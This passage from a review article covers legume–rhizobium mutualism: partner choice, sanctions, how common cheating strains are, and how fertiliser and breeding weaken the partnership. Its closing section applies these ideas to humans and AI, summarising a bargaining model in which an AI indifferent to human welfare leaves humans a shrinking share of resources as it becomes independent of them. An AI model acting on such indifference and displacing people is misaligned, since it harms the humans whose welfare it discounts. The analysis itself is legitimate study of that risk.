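The number of nodules a strain formed depended partly on its rival. About 86% of the variation in a strain's share of the nodules came from consistent differences between strains, and only about 4% came from particular pairings whose results those differences did not predict. A strain that competed well against one rival therefore usually competed well against the others. The strains' growth rates on their own did not predict which would form more nodules.

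Plants benefited from keeping poor strains out. If two strains shared a plant's nodules equally, the plant's growth should be about halfway between its growth with each strain alone. Most plants did better than this, and those that excluded the poorer strain more completely did better still. The result may depend heavily on two useless strains, which formed few or no nodules when a better one was present.

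The strains continued to differ after the nodules had formed. On plants with two strains, the better strain had more live bacteria in its own nodules and a larger share of the bacteria in mixed ones. The study counts both as sanctions, but this interpretation is less certain than in the argon experiment, because natural strains may multiply at different rates in a nodule even if the plant treats them alike. Using mutants isolates the plant's response to fixation but hides any differences in recruitment.

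With two filters, neither has to be strict. If a poor strain founds half as many nodules as a good one and leaves half as many descendants from each, it leaves a quarter as many overall. But a very effective first filter might make the second useless, much as discrimination undermined itself in Foster and Kokko's model. The *Acmispon* results suggest that the second filter is still useful in that plant. They do not show whether the plant chooses among strains or, as in screening, provides conditions in which better strains outcompete the others.

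Partner recognition and sanctions also affect each other's evolution. *Sanctions, partner recognition, and variation in mutualism* (Yoder and Tiffin) describes a model in which separate genes control a host's ability to recognise signals and its ability to sanction. Separate genes also control a symbiont's signal and its cooperation, so a cheater can carry the same signal as a good partner. In the model, symbionts continued to differ without the mutualism breaking down, partly because the evolution of signals and recognition altered the evolution of cooperation and sanctions. Hosts and symbionts moved towards a state in which hosts could begin a partnership without first checking quality, because the incentives that followed favoured cooperation. *Maintenance of variation in mutualism by screening* (Archetti, 2019) proposes screening as another reason why partners continue to differ.

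Yoder and Tiffin predict that hosts, too, can keep differing in how well they recognise signals or how strictly they sanction. The *Acmispon* experiment could not test this because it used plants of a single genotype. Repeating it with many genotypes would show whether plants that recruit poorly make up for it with stricter sanctions.

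## Wild legumes: how common cheating is

The wild strains in the *Acmispon* experiment ranged from useless to highly beneficial, and legumes encounter a similar range in ordinary soil. But a useless strain is not necessarily a cheater. It may have a broken gene or be poorly matched to its host, and leave few descendants.

Maren Friesen, who co-wrote the review *Cheaters must prosper* (Jones and colleagues, 2015), gives its definition of cheating in MSUToday's *its not cheating unless a species gets hurt*. Cheating must raise the cheater's fitness above the average for its own population and lower its partner's fitness below the average for the partner's population. Calling a strain a cheater therefore requires measuring both the strain and its host. Jones and colleagues had considered dropping the word "cheating" because it implies unfairness, which is hard to judge when two species trade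 different things.

| | Strain leaves more descendants than average | Strain leaves fewer descendants than average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts do worse than average with it | Cheater, which tends to spread | Ineffective, and tends to disappear |
| Hosts do better than average with it | Good partner, which tends to spread | Good partner, but tends to disappear |

An experiment that measures only the plants can identify a strain's row in this table but not its column. Chen and colleagues, for example, call any microbe a cheater if it does not return a comparable benefit, so their definition would include the whole top row.

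Both comparisons are with an average, so a cheater can still benefit its host. Porter and Simms (2014), in *Selection for cheating across disparate environments in the legume‐rhizobium mutualism*, stress that cheating need not be parasitism. Selection favours cheating whenever less cooperative partners are fitter than more cooperative ones, even if all of them benefit the host.

Jones and colleagues found many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data to show that any of them met both conditions.

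### Defective strains

Three years earlier, *Widespread fitness alignment in the legume–rhizobium symbiosis* (Friesen, 2012) had compiled the legume studies that measured both partners. Of 80 mutations in rhizobia, 19 lowered the fitness of both plant and bacterium, and four raised both. Two helped the plant but harmed the bacterium, and none helped the bacterium at the plant's expense. This is weaker evidence that cheating is rare than it seems, because laboratory mutations usually disable a gene, which seldom improves anything. A strain might be more likely to start exploiting its host by gaining a gene than by losing one.

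Friesen also pooled experiments on natural strains. Strains that made plants grow larger also formed more nodules (correlation 0.76) and a greater weight of nodules (0.83). Only one study showed a significant conflict. She concluded that most ineffective rhizobia are defective rather than "defectors".

Kiers, Ratcliff and Denison objected in 2013 that experiments with one strain per plant can create such correlations. Suppose a plant with a good strain grows large enough to carry 60 nodules, while a plant with an idle strain stays small and carries 20. The good strain appears three times as fit, although neither plant has discriminated against a strain. If both strains lived on one plant, they would share its sugar, and the idle strain might do just as well. Giving each strain its own plant sets f to 1 in the opening calculation, and at that value helping gives the strain a net benefit even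 without sanctions.

Friesen's figures suggest that the choice of competitor matters. When strains competed for nodules against a standard reference strain, their success had a correlation of 0.65 with plant growth. When they competed against each other or against bacteria already in the soil, the correlation was 0.24, so plant growth accounted for only about 6% of the variation in competitive success. Even this weaker correlation was positive, whereas cheating should make it negative.

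Batstone, Burghardt and Heath (2022), in *Phenotypic and genomic signatures of interspecies cooperation and conflict*, tested competition on a much larger scale. They first grew 191 natural strains of *Sinorhizobium meliloti* one at a time on two lines of *Medicago truncatula*. They then grew 89 of the strains together on the same lines and used DNA from the nodules to estimate how common each strain had become. They counted only the undifferentiated bacteria, because the bacteroids in this plant leave no descendants. On both lines, the strains that increased most in the mixture tended to be those that had given plants greener leaves, a sign of better nitrogen supply, when each strain was grown alone. They found many poor strains but little sign of strains that gained at the host's expense.

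An earlier experiment by Batstone and others let rhizobia evolve on five host lines. *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2020) reports that the more beneficial strain spread quickly in the soil, and on some lines it displaced the other strains within three generations. On four of the five lines, both partners benefited more at the end than at the start.

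*Mutations in legume genes that influence symbiosis create a complex selective landscape* (2026) adds similar evidence from legumes with different defects in their symbiosis genes. Plants that benefited more from nitrogen fixation tended to release more rhizobia, both per nodule and per plant. This shows that a thriving plant is good for its rhizobia as a group, but it doesn't show which of them gain most.

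*Community interactions among microbes give rise to host-microbiome mutualisms* (2024) looked for cheaters outside the legumes, in bacteria that live with duckweed, a small floating plant. In both populations, bacteria that did well tended to live on plants that did well, and no strain met the two conditions for cheating. The researchers had not selected helpful strains and had expected to pick up a few that cause disease.

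Megan Frederickson, who had doubted that cheaters shaped host sanctions, reached a similar view of mutualisms in her 2017 paper *Mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown*.

### Strains that gain by giving less

Most of the pairs in Friesen's survey had not evolved together, and neither *Medicago* line in the 2022 experiment was likely to have met its strains in the wild. Friesen infers that the interests of plants and rhizobia are aligned by default. But a strain that has evolved to exploit local plants might not gain the same advantage on a plant from elsewhere, so these experiments could miss the most important cheaters.

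Porter and Simms tested the annual plant *Medicago polymorpha* and its bacterial symbiont *Ensifer medicae*, both from a natural population. They put one strain on each plant and compared the strains' average performance across 18 plant lineages. The strains that helped plants less formed larger nodules, and this held in contrasting environments. They found no corresponding selection for plants that gave their bacteria less.

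This is the opposite of what single-strain experiments usually find, and the bias that Kiers and her co-authors described cannot explain it. But a plant with only one strain has nothing to compare it with, and a pea, for example, lets a mediocre strain's nodules grow large when it has no better strain. The experiment therefore shows that rhizobia can gain by cheating when hosts have no choice, but not that they would still gain on a plant that also housed better strains.

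In *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia*, Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues (2019) selected 30 isolates of *Bradyrhizobium* from six wild Californian populations of *Acmispon strigosus*, a small annual legume. They tested each isolate on two plant lines from its own site and on three hosts used for every isolate, again with one strain per plant. After eight weeks, local plants given one of the 26 isolates that formed nodules weighed, on average, 7.5 times as much as plants without bacteria.

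The team judged a strain's success by the weight of its nodules and by how common its genotype was at its home site. Strains that helped the plant more tended to have less common genotypes. The correlation was about −0.40 for genes on the main chromosome and −0.42 for symbiosis genes, and both were only just statistically significant. Nodule weight was not significantly related to benefit to the plant.

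Two strains from the same desert population show how the columns of the table differ. Isolate 155 was the least helpful on local hosts, which grew to only 1.6 times the weight of plants without bacteria. Its nodules averaged 0.12 milligrams, compared with 0.17 for all isolates, so by this measure it was ineffective. Isolate 156 roughly tripled its hosts' weight, still far below the average benefit, but formed 15.4 milligrams of nodules per plant, nearly twice the average. Its genotype was also unusually common. It was the only isolate that counted as a cheater by every measure, though isolate 160 qualified on nodule weight alone.

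The team deliberately chose both rare and common genotypes, so the figure of one isolate in 26 can't be used to estimate how common cheaters are. The negative correlations could also have appeared without any cheating, because they pool all six sites, which differed greatly in how much plants benefited from their bacteria. If a site with weak benefits happened to have only a few genotypes, each would be common there, and pooling the sites could then link common genotypes with weak benefits.

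Isolate 156 is a stronger case because several measures support it, but the team weighed its nodules without counting the bacteria inside. Plants from its home site do not adjust nodule size to strain quality, yet all the *A. strigosus* lines tested so far limit how much ineffective bacteria multiply in their nodules. A heavy nodule could therefore contain fewer live bacteria than its weight suggests.

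Two known mechanisms support the idea that some rhizobia exploit their hosts. Some strains of *S. meliloti* carry a gene, *hrrP*, that can block nitrogen fixation while the strain forms five to ten times as many nodules and multiplies more within them. A strain of *Bradyrhizobium elkanii* that fixes little nitrogen but competes well makes a compound that stops the plant from limiting its nodules. Soybeans have a gene variant that shuts out bacteria that make the compound, and some *Medicago* lines block the effects of *hrrP*. Gano-Cohen and colleagues take these defences as a sign of an arms race. If they are right, cheaters have shaped at least some host defences, contrary to Frederickson's doubts about sanctions.

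However, a gene's effect in the laboratory poorly predicts its effect in the wild. Wendlandt, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiating mutualism*, tested *hrrP* in strains from a natural population and found effects ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. The effects also varied with host genotype and from year to year.

Cheaters can exist without endangering the partnership. Gano-Cohen and colleagues write that researchers have rarely found evidence that exploiters made a mutualism collapse or turn into parasitism.

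### Nodule number, nodule size and the next generation

The number of descendants a strain leaves in the soil depends on how many nodules it forms, how many living bacteria each one releases, and how many of those survive until new roots grow. Suppose strain A forms 40 nodules that each release a million bacteria, and strain B forms 20 larger nodules that each release three million. B releases more bacteria in total, 60 million to A's 40 million, despite forming fewer nodules. But if a tenth of A's bacteria survive until the next season and only a twentieth of B's do, A leaves more descendants, four million to B's three million.

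Real strains also rank differently on different measures. Ehinger, Mohr and colleagues (2014), in *Specialization-generalization trade-off in a Bradyrhizobium symbiosis with wild legume hosts*, found that on *A. strigosus*, strains from related plants formed slightly fewer but much larger nodules than strains from lupines. In Batstone and colleagues' experiment, strains with larger nodules also tended to form fewer of them. The *Ensifer* strain T173, described in *Priority effects alter interaction outcomes in a legume–rhizobium mutualism*, forms many small white nodules that fix no nitrogen, and plants do worse with it than with no rhizobia. A researcher who counted its nodules might classify it as a cheater, while one who weighed each nodule might classify it as ineffective.

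| Study | Partners | Measure of the strain's success | Relationship with benefit to the host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friesen | Mostly pairs that had not evolved together | Nodule number and total weight | Positive |
| Friesen | As above | Competition with soil bacteria or other strains | Weakly positive |
| Porter and Simms | Wild *Medicago polymorpha* and its own rhizobia | Nodule size | Negative |
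| Batstone and colleagues | *Medicago truncatula* and unfamiliar natural strains | Nodule number | None with shoot weight |
| Batstone and colleagues | As above | Nodule weight | Positive with shoot weight |
| Batstone and colleagues | As above | Increase in a mixture of 89 strains | Positive with shoot weight on one of two plant lines |
| Gano-Cohen and colleagues | Wild *Acmispon* and local strains | Nodule weight | None |
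| Gano-Cohen and colleagues | As above | Genotype frequency in the field | Negative |

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. In two of these studies, the same strains and plants yield different answers depending on the measure. But the choice of measure cannot explain why less helpful strains had larger nodules in Porter and Simms' experiment and smaller ones in Batstone and colleagues'. Nor can the number of strains per plant, since both experiments used one. The more obvious difference is that only Porter and Simms used partners that live together in the wild.

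A strain's share of the nodules in a mixture is a better measure than nodule number or size alone, because it includes competition between strains. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* (2026) finds that strains affect each other mostly while nodules are forming. In five of the six pairs whose strains coexisted but influenced each other's success, the strains differed significantly in their ability to win nodules. A study would miss this if it compared only the size of established nodules, and would miss any cheaters in shared nodules if it treated each nodule as one strain. *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* reports such shared nodules in alfalfa.

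None of these experiments followed the bacteria through a winter or a dry season in the soil. Genotype frequency in the field reflects losses during those seasons, but also migration and chance. Symbiosis genes can move between strains, so a common version of a gene may have spread without its original carriers leaving many descendants.

### Why hosts stay choosy

In Foster and Kokko's model, choosy hosts can remove the benefit of being choosy by making poor strains rare. A host with choosiness c favours a symbiont in proportion to e^(bc), where b is the symbiont's level of cooperation, from 0 to 1. When c is 1, the host favours a full cooperator about 2.7 times as much as a symbiont that does not cooperate. If half the symbionts cooperate fully and the rest do not cooperate at all, choice raises the average cooperation the host receives from 0.5 to 0.73. If only one in 100 does not cooperate,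 choice raises the average from 0.99 to 0.996.

Suppose being choosy burdens a host as much as a 0.02 fall in average cooperation would. Choice then benefits the host only while more than about 3% of symbionts are idle. The 0.02 is invented, but small burdens were also enough for cooperation to collapse in the model. In one simulation where it did, choice never lowered the hosts' average fitness by more than 5%, and the reduction was under 2% when the symbionts stopped cooperating.

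A steady supply of poor partners can prevent this collapse even if they aren't cheaters. In one version of the model, choice persisted when mutation moved a tenth of the symbionts at each level of cooperation down to the next level every generation, which is a high rate. But Foster and Kokko point out that environmental differences would also help maintain choice, because a host benefits directly from avoiding a poor partner, whatever made it poor. Friesen's defective strains could therefore maintain choice in legumes even if true cheaters are as rare as she thinks.

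A host can also favour better strains only if it carries both good and poor ones. *Population structure reduces benefits from partner choice in mutualistic symbiosis* (Akçay, 2017) models what happens when related symbionts cluster on the same host. Suppose a plant has four units of sugar for four nodules and gives a good nodule twice as much as an idle one. With two nodules of each kind, the good ones get 1.33 units each and the idle ones 0.67. If the strains instead live in separate patches of soil, one plant may have four good nodules and its neighbour four idle ones. Every nodule then gets one unit, so the good strain loses its advantage even though both plants are as choosy as before.

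That calculation assumes that both plants have the same amount to give. Akçay also considers hosts that give more when they receive more, which is partner fidelity feedback. If the plant with good nodules has six units and its neighbour has two, good nodules get 1.5 units each and idle ones 0.5, a larger difference than on the mixed plant. Clustering therefore weakens choice and strengthens feedback, and the net effect depends on how much a host's supplies grow with the help it receives. Clustering inside a nodule, however, makes a sanction against the whole nodule more accurate. Choice therefore works best when each nodule holds one strain and each plant holds several.

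Variation may also persist because the best strain differs from plant to plant. In *Context dependence in the coevolution of plant and rhizobial mutualists*, Heath and Tiffin (2007) grew plants from ten natural populations of *Medicago truncatula* with two strains and found that the more beneficial strain depended on the plant's genotype. Batstone and colleagues found 168 genetic variants in their rhizobia that affected both partners, but only 15 did so on both plant lines. The genes behind shared benefits were also unusually diverse, as expected if different hosts kept favouring different versions.

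Rare strains may also have an advantage. In *Widespread Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Maintains Diversity in the Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, Siler and Friesen argue that a rare strain tends to form more nodules than its numbers in the soil would predict. A strain that makes up 1% of the bacteria but forms 10% of the nodules will become more common, whether or not it helps the plant. The separate genes for signals and cooperation that Yoder and Tiffin describe may also maintain variation.

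Isolates 155 and 156 were also among the least helpful strains on the three common hosts, so differences in which strains help each host probably do not explain them. Gano-Cohen and colleagues suggest instead that plants like those at the isolates' home site, which do not adjust nodule size to the quality of the strain, may provide a refuge for poor partners.

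## Fertilised clover and bred soybeans: when the host needs its partner less

Even the best strain of rhizobia is of little use to a plant that already has enough nitrogen. Legumes use more carbon to get nitrogen from rhizobia than from the soil, so they tend to invest less in rhizobia as soil nitrogen increases, according to *Rhizobial nitrogen fixation efficiency shapes endosphere bacterial communities*.

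The same bacteria can go from an asset to a burden as soil nitrogen rises, even if they keep doing the same work. Suppose a plant's growth is the square root of the nitrogen it obtains, and its nodules supply 5 units of nitrogen but use sugar that would otherwise have added 0.4 to its growth. If the soil supplies 4 units, the nodules raise growth from 2 to 3, a net gain of 0.6 after subtracting the lost sugar. If the soil supplies 100 units, they raise growth from 10 to only about 10.25, a net loss of 0.15. The nodules become a net loss when the soil supplies more than about 37 units.

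Biologists call this range the mutualism-parasitism continuum. At the parasitic end, one partner gains at the other's expense. A relationship's place on the continuum depends on the conditions as well as on the two species. Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, studied two yeast strains that each supply an amino acid the other needs. Depending on how much of the amino acids was freely available, the relationship between the strains could be essential to both, competitive or parasitic.

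A parasite in this sense is not necessarily a cheater. In the example's rich soil, even the strain that fixes the most nitrogen would leave the plant worse off than having no rhizobia.

A plant that could refuse every nodule above 37 units would never do worse than it would alone. Rich soil therefore turns rhizobia into parasites only if the plant's control over them is slow or incomplete. The fertilised *Medicago* plants described earlier shut their nodules down. *Nitrogen deposition decreases the benefits of symbiosis in a native legume* tested *Acmispon strigosus* seedlings across the range of nitrogen levels that the plant meets in California. The seedlings benefited less from rhizobia as nitrogen rose, but they still benefited.

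### Three changes that look alike

If legumes in a fertilised field gain little from their rhizobia, there are at least three possible reasons, and each needs a different experiment.

| Change | Experiment that isolates it |
| --- | --- |
| The host's immediate benefit falls | Grow the same plants and strains in poor and rich soil |
| The symbionts evolve to give less | Take strains from poor and rich soil and test them on the same plants under the same conditions |
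| The host evolves to discriminate less, or to do without the partner | Grow older and newer hosts with the same strains |

The immediate benefit of the partnership can recover as soon as the soil is poor again. Evolved changes last longer, so a plant in poor soil may then have partners that provide too little, or defences too weak to control cheats.

It is unclear whether fertiliser should make rhizobia evolve to provide less nitrogen. In the opening calculation, if a well-fed plant reduces the full return from 0.6 to 0.15, a strain that uses 0.2 to fix nitrogen loses 0.05 even when it recovers the whole return. But a well-fed plant can also be stricter with poor strains, as one soybean experiment with nitrate suggested. *Mediating Mutualisms* (Kiers, West and Denison, 2002) predicted that fertiliser would favour parasitic strains unless hosts impose sanctions, while models by West and colleagues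 in the same year predicted that soil nitrogen would hardly affect the evolution of fixation. As *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* points out, those models assume that plants in rich soil consistently sanction even moderately poor strains, and few experiments have reported that.

### Clover rhizobia after decades of fertiliser

Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015), in *Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists*, tested the prediction at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan. Six fields there each contain a pair of plots, one that had received nitrogen for 22 years and one that had received none. The team isolated rhizobia from legume nodules in both kinds of plot. In a greenhouse, they tested 63 strains, 28 from fertilised plots and 35 from unfertilised ones, on three species of clover, with one strain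 on each plant.

Plants with strains from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass and contained less chlorophyll. The plants never grew in the fertilised soil, so the loss must have come from the bacteria. However, the experiment had only six pairs of plots, and strains from the same plot may be closely related, so it had far fewer independent comparisons than strains.

Plant growth alone cannot show whether these strains were cheaters. Where plants need little nitrogen from their partners, strains that fix less might leave more descendants, which would make them cheaters. Alternatively, selection for fixation may have weakened, letting defective strains survive that would once have disappeared.

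*Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia* (Gordon, Klinger and colleagues, 2016) looked for the genes responsible. In clover rhizobia, the genes for forming nodules and fixing nitrogen sit on a plasmid, a separate piece of DNA that can move between bacteria. Differences in *nifD*, which encodes part of the nitrogen-fixing enzyme nitrogenase, accounted for much of the variation in how well the 63 strains benefited their hosts. This suggests that the poorer partners fix nitrogen less efficiently, rather than that the signals that start a nodule have changed. The evidence is thin, because the team could read the gene in only 55 strains and found just 16 informative positions in it.

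Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, returned to the Michigan plots after 33 years of fertiliser. They mixed soil from each plot with liquid, rather than isolating strains, and added a little to pots of clover seedlings, 288 in all. None of the plants received nitrogen. After eight weeks, those given soil from fertilised plots had 55% less aboveground biomass than the others.

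This loss is much larger than the one in 2015, probably because the earlier test gave every plant a strain that could form nodules, whereas clover in the field first has to encounter one. DNA sequencing showed that the type of *Rhizobium* that dominates clover nodules had a share of the rhizobia and their relatives about a third as large in fertilised soil as in unfertilised soil. Where this type was scarcer, clover was less likely to form nodules at all. The genus as a whole had not declined, because other types of *Rhizobium* had replaced this one. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* reports that the 2015 study found the same families of rhizobia in both kinds of plot, but a comparison of families would have missed this change.

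The bacteria inside the nodules had also got worse. A version of the symbiosis plasmid that earlier work had linked to poor nitrogen fixation was more than 28 times as common in nodules formed with soil from fertilised plots. The same versions had turned up in the earlier collection, so the shift lasted beyond a single year. Random decay is a less likely explanation, because it should produce many different defective plasmids rather than make one version common. But selection might have favoured something else that this plasmid carries, with poor fixation as a side effect.

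Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the clover's loss to scarcer partners and half to poorer ones, but it is safer to conclude only that both matter. They estimated that scarcity reduced plant biomass by 0.44 standard deviations and the poor plasmid reduced it by 0.25. The two estimates did not differ significantly, but that doesn't show that they are equal, and the smaller one narrowly missed statistical significance in the model.

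The distinction affects what might repair the partnership. If clover mainly lacks partners, adding even mediocre rhizobia to the soil could help. But if other soil bacteria have displaced the good partner, they may displace it again after it is reintroduced.

It is also unclear whether nitrogen itself made the rhizobia worse. Fertiliser helps other plants outgrow clover, so clover gets less light and legumes become scarcer. With fewer hosts, rhizobia spend more generations in the soil, where the ability to fix nitrogen for a plant is no use to them. GEMS's *untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment*, a project page from a symbiosis research programme in Illinois, describes an experiment that varies nitrogen, light and legume density to separate these causes.

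### Where rhizobia did not get worse

Other studies have not found the same decline. In *Wild legumes maintain beneficial soil rhizobia populations despite decades of nitrogen deposition*, Wendlandt, Gano‑Cohen and colleagues (2022) sampled *Acmispon strigosus* and its soil microbes at sites with different levels of nitrogen pollution, and found that the more polluted sites still had beneficial rhizobia. Schmidt, Weese and Lau, two of whom had worked on the 2015 study, found that crop management had little effect on how much rhizobia benefited their hosts.

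Neither result directly contradicts the Michigan one. Crop management also changes the soil's structure and organic matter, which could hide an effect of fertiliser. Pollution may add less nitrogen than the Michigan plots received, which was typical of agriculture. *Acmispon* may control its rhizobia better than clover does, or remain common enough in polluted soil to keep selecting for good ones. But both positive results come from one field station, so they show only that a decline in rhizobia can follow the use of fertiliser.

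### Soybeans bred in fertile soil

Plant breeders usually work in well-fertilised fields. A soybean that wastes sugar on useless nodules might do badly in poor soil, but in a fertilised trial it may yield as much as other soybeans, so the breeder has no reason to discard it. Over many rounds of selection, soybeans could lose the ability to control rhizobia without breeders noticing.

In *Human selection and the relaxation of legume defences against ineffective rhizobia*, Kiers, Hutton and Denison (2007) looked for this loss by growing six soybean cultivars, representing 60 years of breeding, with a mix of effective and ineffective rhizobia. According to the review *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, the newer cultivars produced less seed than the older ones and fell further short of the yield they could reach with effective rhizobia alone.

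The second comparison matters more because it measures each cultivar against its own potential, which removes differences in yield that have nothing to do with rhizobia. In an invented example, an old cultivar yields 50 units with good rhizobia alone and 45 with a mixture, while a new one yields 60 and 42. The new cultivar has the greater potential, but it reaches only 70% of it with mixed strains, compared with 90% for the old one.

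This is reasonable evidence that newer soybeans cope less well with poor partners, but weaker evidence that their sanctions have relaxed. A cultivar could also do badly in a mixture because it lets more of the poor strain into its roots, or because it needs more nitrogen and suffers more from any shortfall. Counting the live rhizobia in good and poor nodules on each cultivar would show whether the plant treats the two kinds of nodule differently.

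The comparison also cannot show that fertile soil was the cause. Breeders changed many traits over those 60 years, and six cultivars are too few to separate their effects. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* describes two explanations. Selection for discrimination may have weakened in rich soil, or breeders may have favoured another trait, such as disease resistance, that interferes with the symbiosis. Researchers could distinguish between these by breeding soybeans from the same ancestors in rich and poor soil, then testing the descendants with mixed strains, though this would take many years.

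The evidence from other crops is mixed. Peas, broad beans and modern chickpeas form partnerships with a narrower range of rhizobia than their wild relatives do, but a plant that accepts few kinds of bacteria can still be good at penalising those that fix little or no nitrogen. In peanuts, *Mapping of QTLs Associated with Biological Nitrogen Fixation Traits in Peanuts* found that gene variants from wild relatives reduced growth and nodule formation. Breeding may have improved the symbiosis, or the wild variants may have been tested with the wrong partner, because the strain used came from Senegal, while the wild relatives come from South America and fix more nitrogen with rhizobia from Argentina. The study did not test sanctions.

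### Doing without the partner

A host that gains less from its partner may eventually do without it. In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms distinguished three ways a mutualism can end: one partner becomes a parasite, a partner returns to living independently, or a partner goes extinct. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) adds a fourth, in which the host leaves its old partner to cooperate with a new one.

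A mutualist that becomes a parasite keeps taking from its host, so the host can still gain by withholding food or attacking it. If one partner instead abandons the other, the exchange ends and neither has anything left to withhold. Abandonment harms whichever partner still needed the other, so AI systems that stop needing humans would pose a different problem from ones that exploit them.

Ending a mutualism can also be better for both partners. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids and faced stresses that threatened both. Bacteria that became able to live alone survived. Depending on a struggling partner had made it harder for them to adapt.

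The broadest evidence on hosts abandoning their partners comes from plants and their root fungi. For *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (2018), Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues recorded whether 3,736 species of seed plants associate with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, then used the plants' family tree to estimate when lineages had gained or lost the partnership. The ancestor of all seed plants almost certainly had it, and most lineages have kept it for more than 350 million years. About 25 lineages have lost it completely.

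Most of those lineages have another source of nutrients. Some switched to different root fungi, as pines did more than 200 million years ago, or to nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others abandoned these partnerships and became carnivorous, parasitised other plants or fungi, or grew cluster roots, which are dense tufts of fine rootlets that extract phosphorus from very poor soil.

Werner and colleagues tested whether the two changes were connected by comparing two models of evolution, one in which a plant's chance of losing the fungi depends on whether it has an alternative, and one in which the chance is the same either way. The first model fitted far better, even when the team assumed that a quarter of the records of which plants have the fungi were wrong.

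The reconstructions suggest that some lineages had another source of nutrients before they lost the fungi, while others lost the fungi first and evolved an alternative soon afterwards. Plants with neither all lost the fungi within the last 30 million years, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Older lineages with neither may have died out or regained the fungi. The association between losing the fungi and having an alternative therefore partly reflects which plants survived, and not only why plants lost the fungi.

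Some of the recent cases may not be exceptions. *Arabis alpina*, a member of the cabbage family, lacks mycorrhizal fungi but gets phosphate from an unrelated, recently discovered fungus.

Plants also tend not to keep two sources of nutrients for long. A second partner often provides much the same nutrients as the fungi, and the plant has to feed both. Legumes may be able to keep both fungi and rhizobia because the two provide mainly different nutrients. However, a review of experiments found that plants with both generally did not grow more than the separate benefits of each partner would predict.

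Cheating may have started some of these losses. A plant whose fungi had become parasites would benefit from abandoning them, but millions of years later its descendants would look the same as those of a plant that had merely found something better. On the symbiont's side, studies of bacterial family trees suggest that bacteria seldom stop being mutualists, and that when they do, they more often return to living freely than become parasites.

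## Humans and AI: dependence and bargaining

Most of the plant lineages that lost their root fungi have another source of nutrients. Anyone who expects humans and AI to remain partners because each needs the other must assume that AI systems will not find a comparable substitute for what humans supply, such as labour, chips and electricity.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects several versions of this hope. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that when AI complements human workers, people remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks humans have a lasting advantage because people care about other people. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. Two others expect the relationship to stay good for different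 reasons. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI will remain subordinate because humans set its goals, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks a law that all parties accept would let humans live on income from what they own.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton disagrees with all of them. He argues that AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion using a bargaining model. In the model, "care" is the weight, α, that the AI gives human welfare relative to its own goal. At α = 0 the AI gives humans resources only in return for something, and at α = 1 it pursues only human welfare. Mohseni infers the weight from behaviour and makes no claim about what AI systems feel.

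### What bargaining guarantees

A relationship with AI is a mutualism only if humans are better off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed, which for humans may be less than they had before AI.

Suppose human welfare was 100 before AI, and that without an agreement AI systems would outbid humans for land and energy, reducing human welfare to 50. Humans would do better to accept an offer of 70 than to refuse it. The agreement would be peaceful and voluntary, but humans would be worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni uses the world before AI as the baseline for judging a peaceful outcome, whereas earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI mostly asked whether the two would fight, and so compared peace with war.

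### How much an indifferent AI would leave

In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, the AI uses the rest to produce κ(1 − x) of whatever its goal is, where κ is its capability. This requires x to be at least w, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Without human contributions, the AI produces a fraction θ of what it otherwise could. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence, which is 0 if the AI can produce nothing without humans and 1 if it can produce just as much without them.

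An AI with no care for humans compares two outcomes. Alone, with all the resources, it produces κθ. With human help, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the partnership only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

Let h be the share that humans need to be as well off as before AI. An agreement can benefit both sides only if some share is above h, at least w and below 1 − θ. Such a share exists when

θ < 1 − max(h, w).

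Mohseni takes human welfare to be 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1, so they are as well off with AI when sx = 1. The share they need is therefore h = 1/s. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, humans need one fifth of all resources, and the limit on independence is 0.8 as long as w is no larger than one fifth. At an independence of 0.9, an indifferent AI would leave humans at most a tenth of the resources, which would give them at most about 62% of their welfare before AI.

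An AI's capability does not affect the largest share it would give up, because capability appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. With an independence of 0.5, an AI of capability 100 produces 50 alone, but keeps 80 if it works with humans and leaves them a fifth of the output. At capability 1,000, the figures are 500 and 800. In both cases, the largest share the AI would give up is half.

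Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI's output when bargaining fails. Suppose they could destroy 20 units, which is a fifth of the maximum output of an AI with capability 100. At an independence of 0.9, that AI would give up to 0.3 of the resources instead of 0.1, enough for humans to keep their former welfare. At capability 1,000, the same damage is 2% of maximum output, and the AI would give no more than 0.12. This leverage therefore weakens as capability grows, unless the damage humans can do grows in proportion. Even when the threat works, the relationship is not a mutualism if the AI would have done better without humans.

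### Why humans can lose earlier

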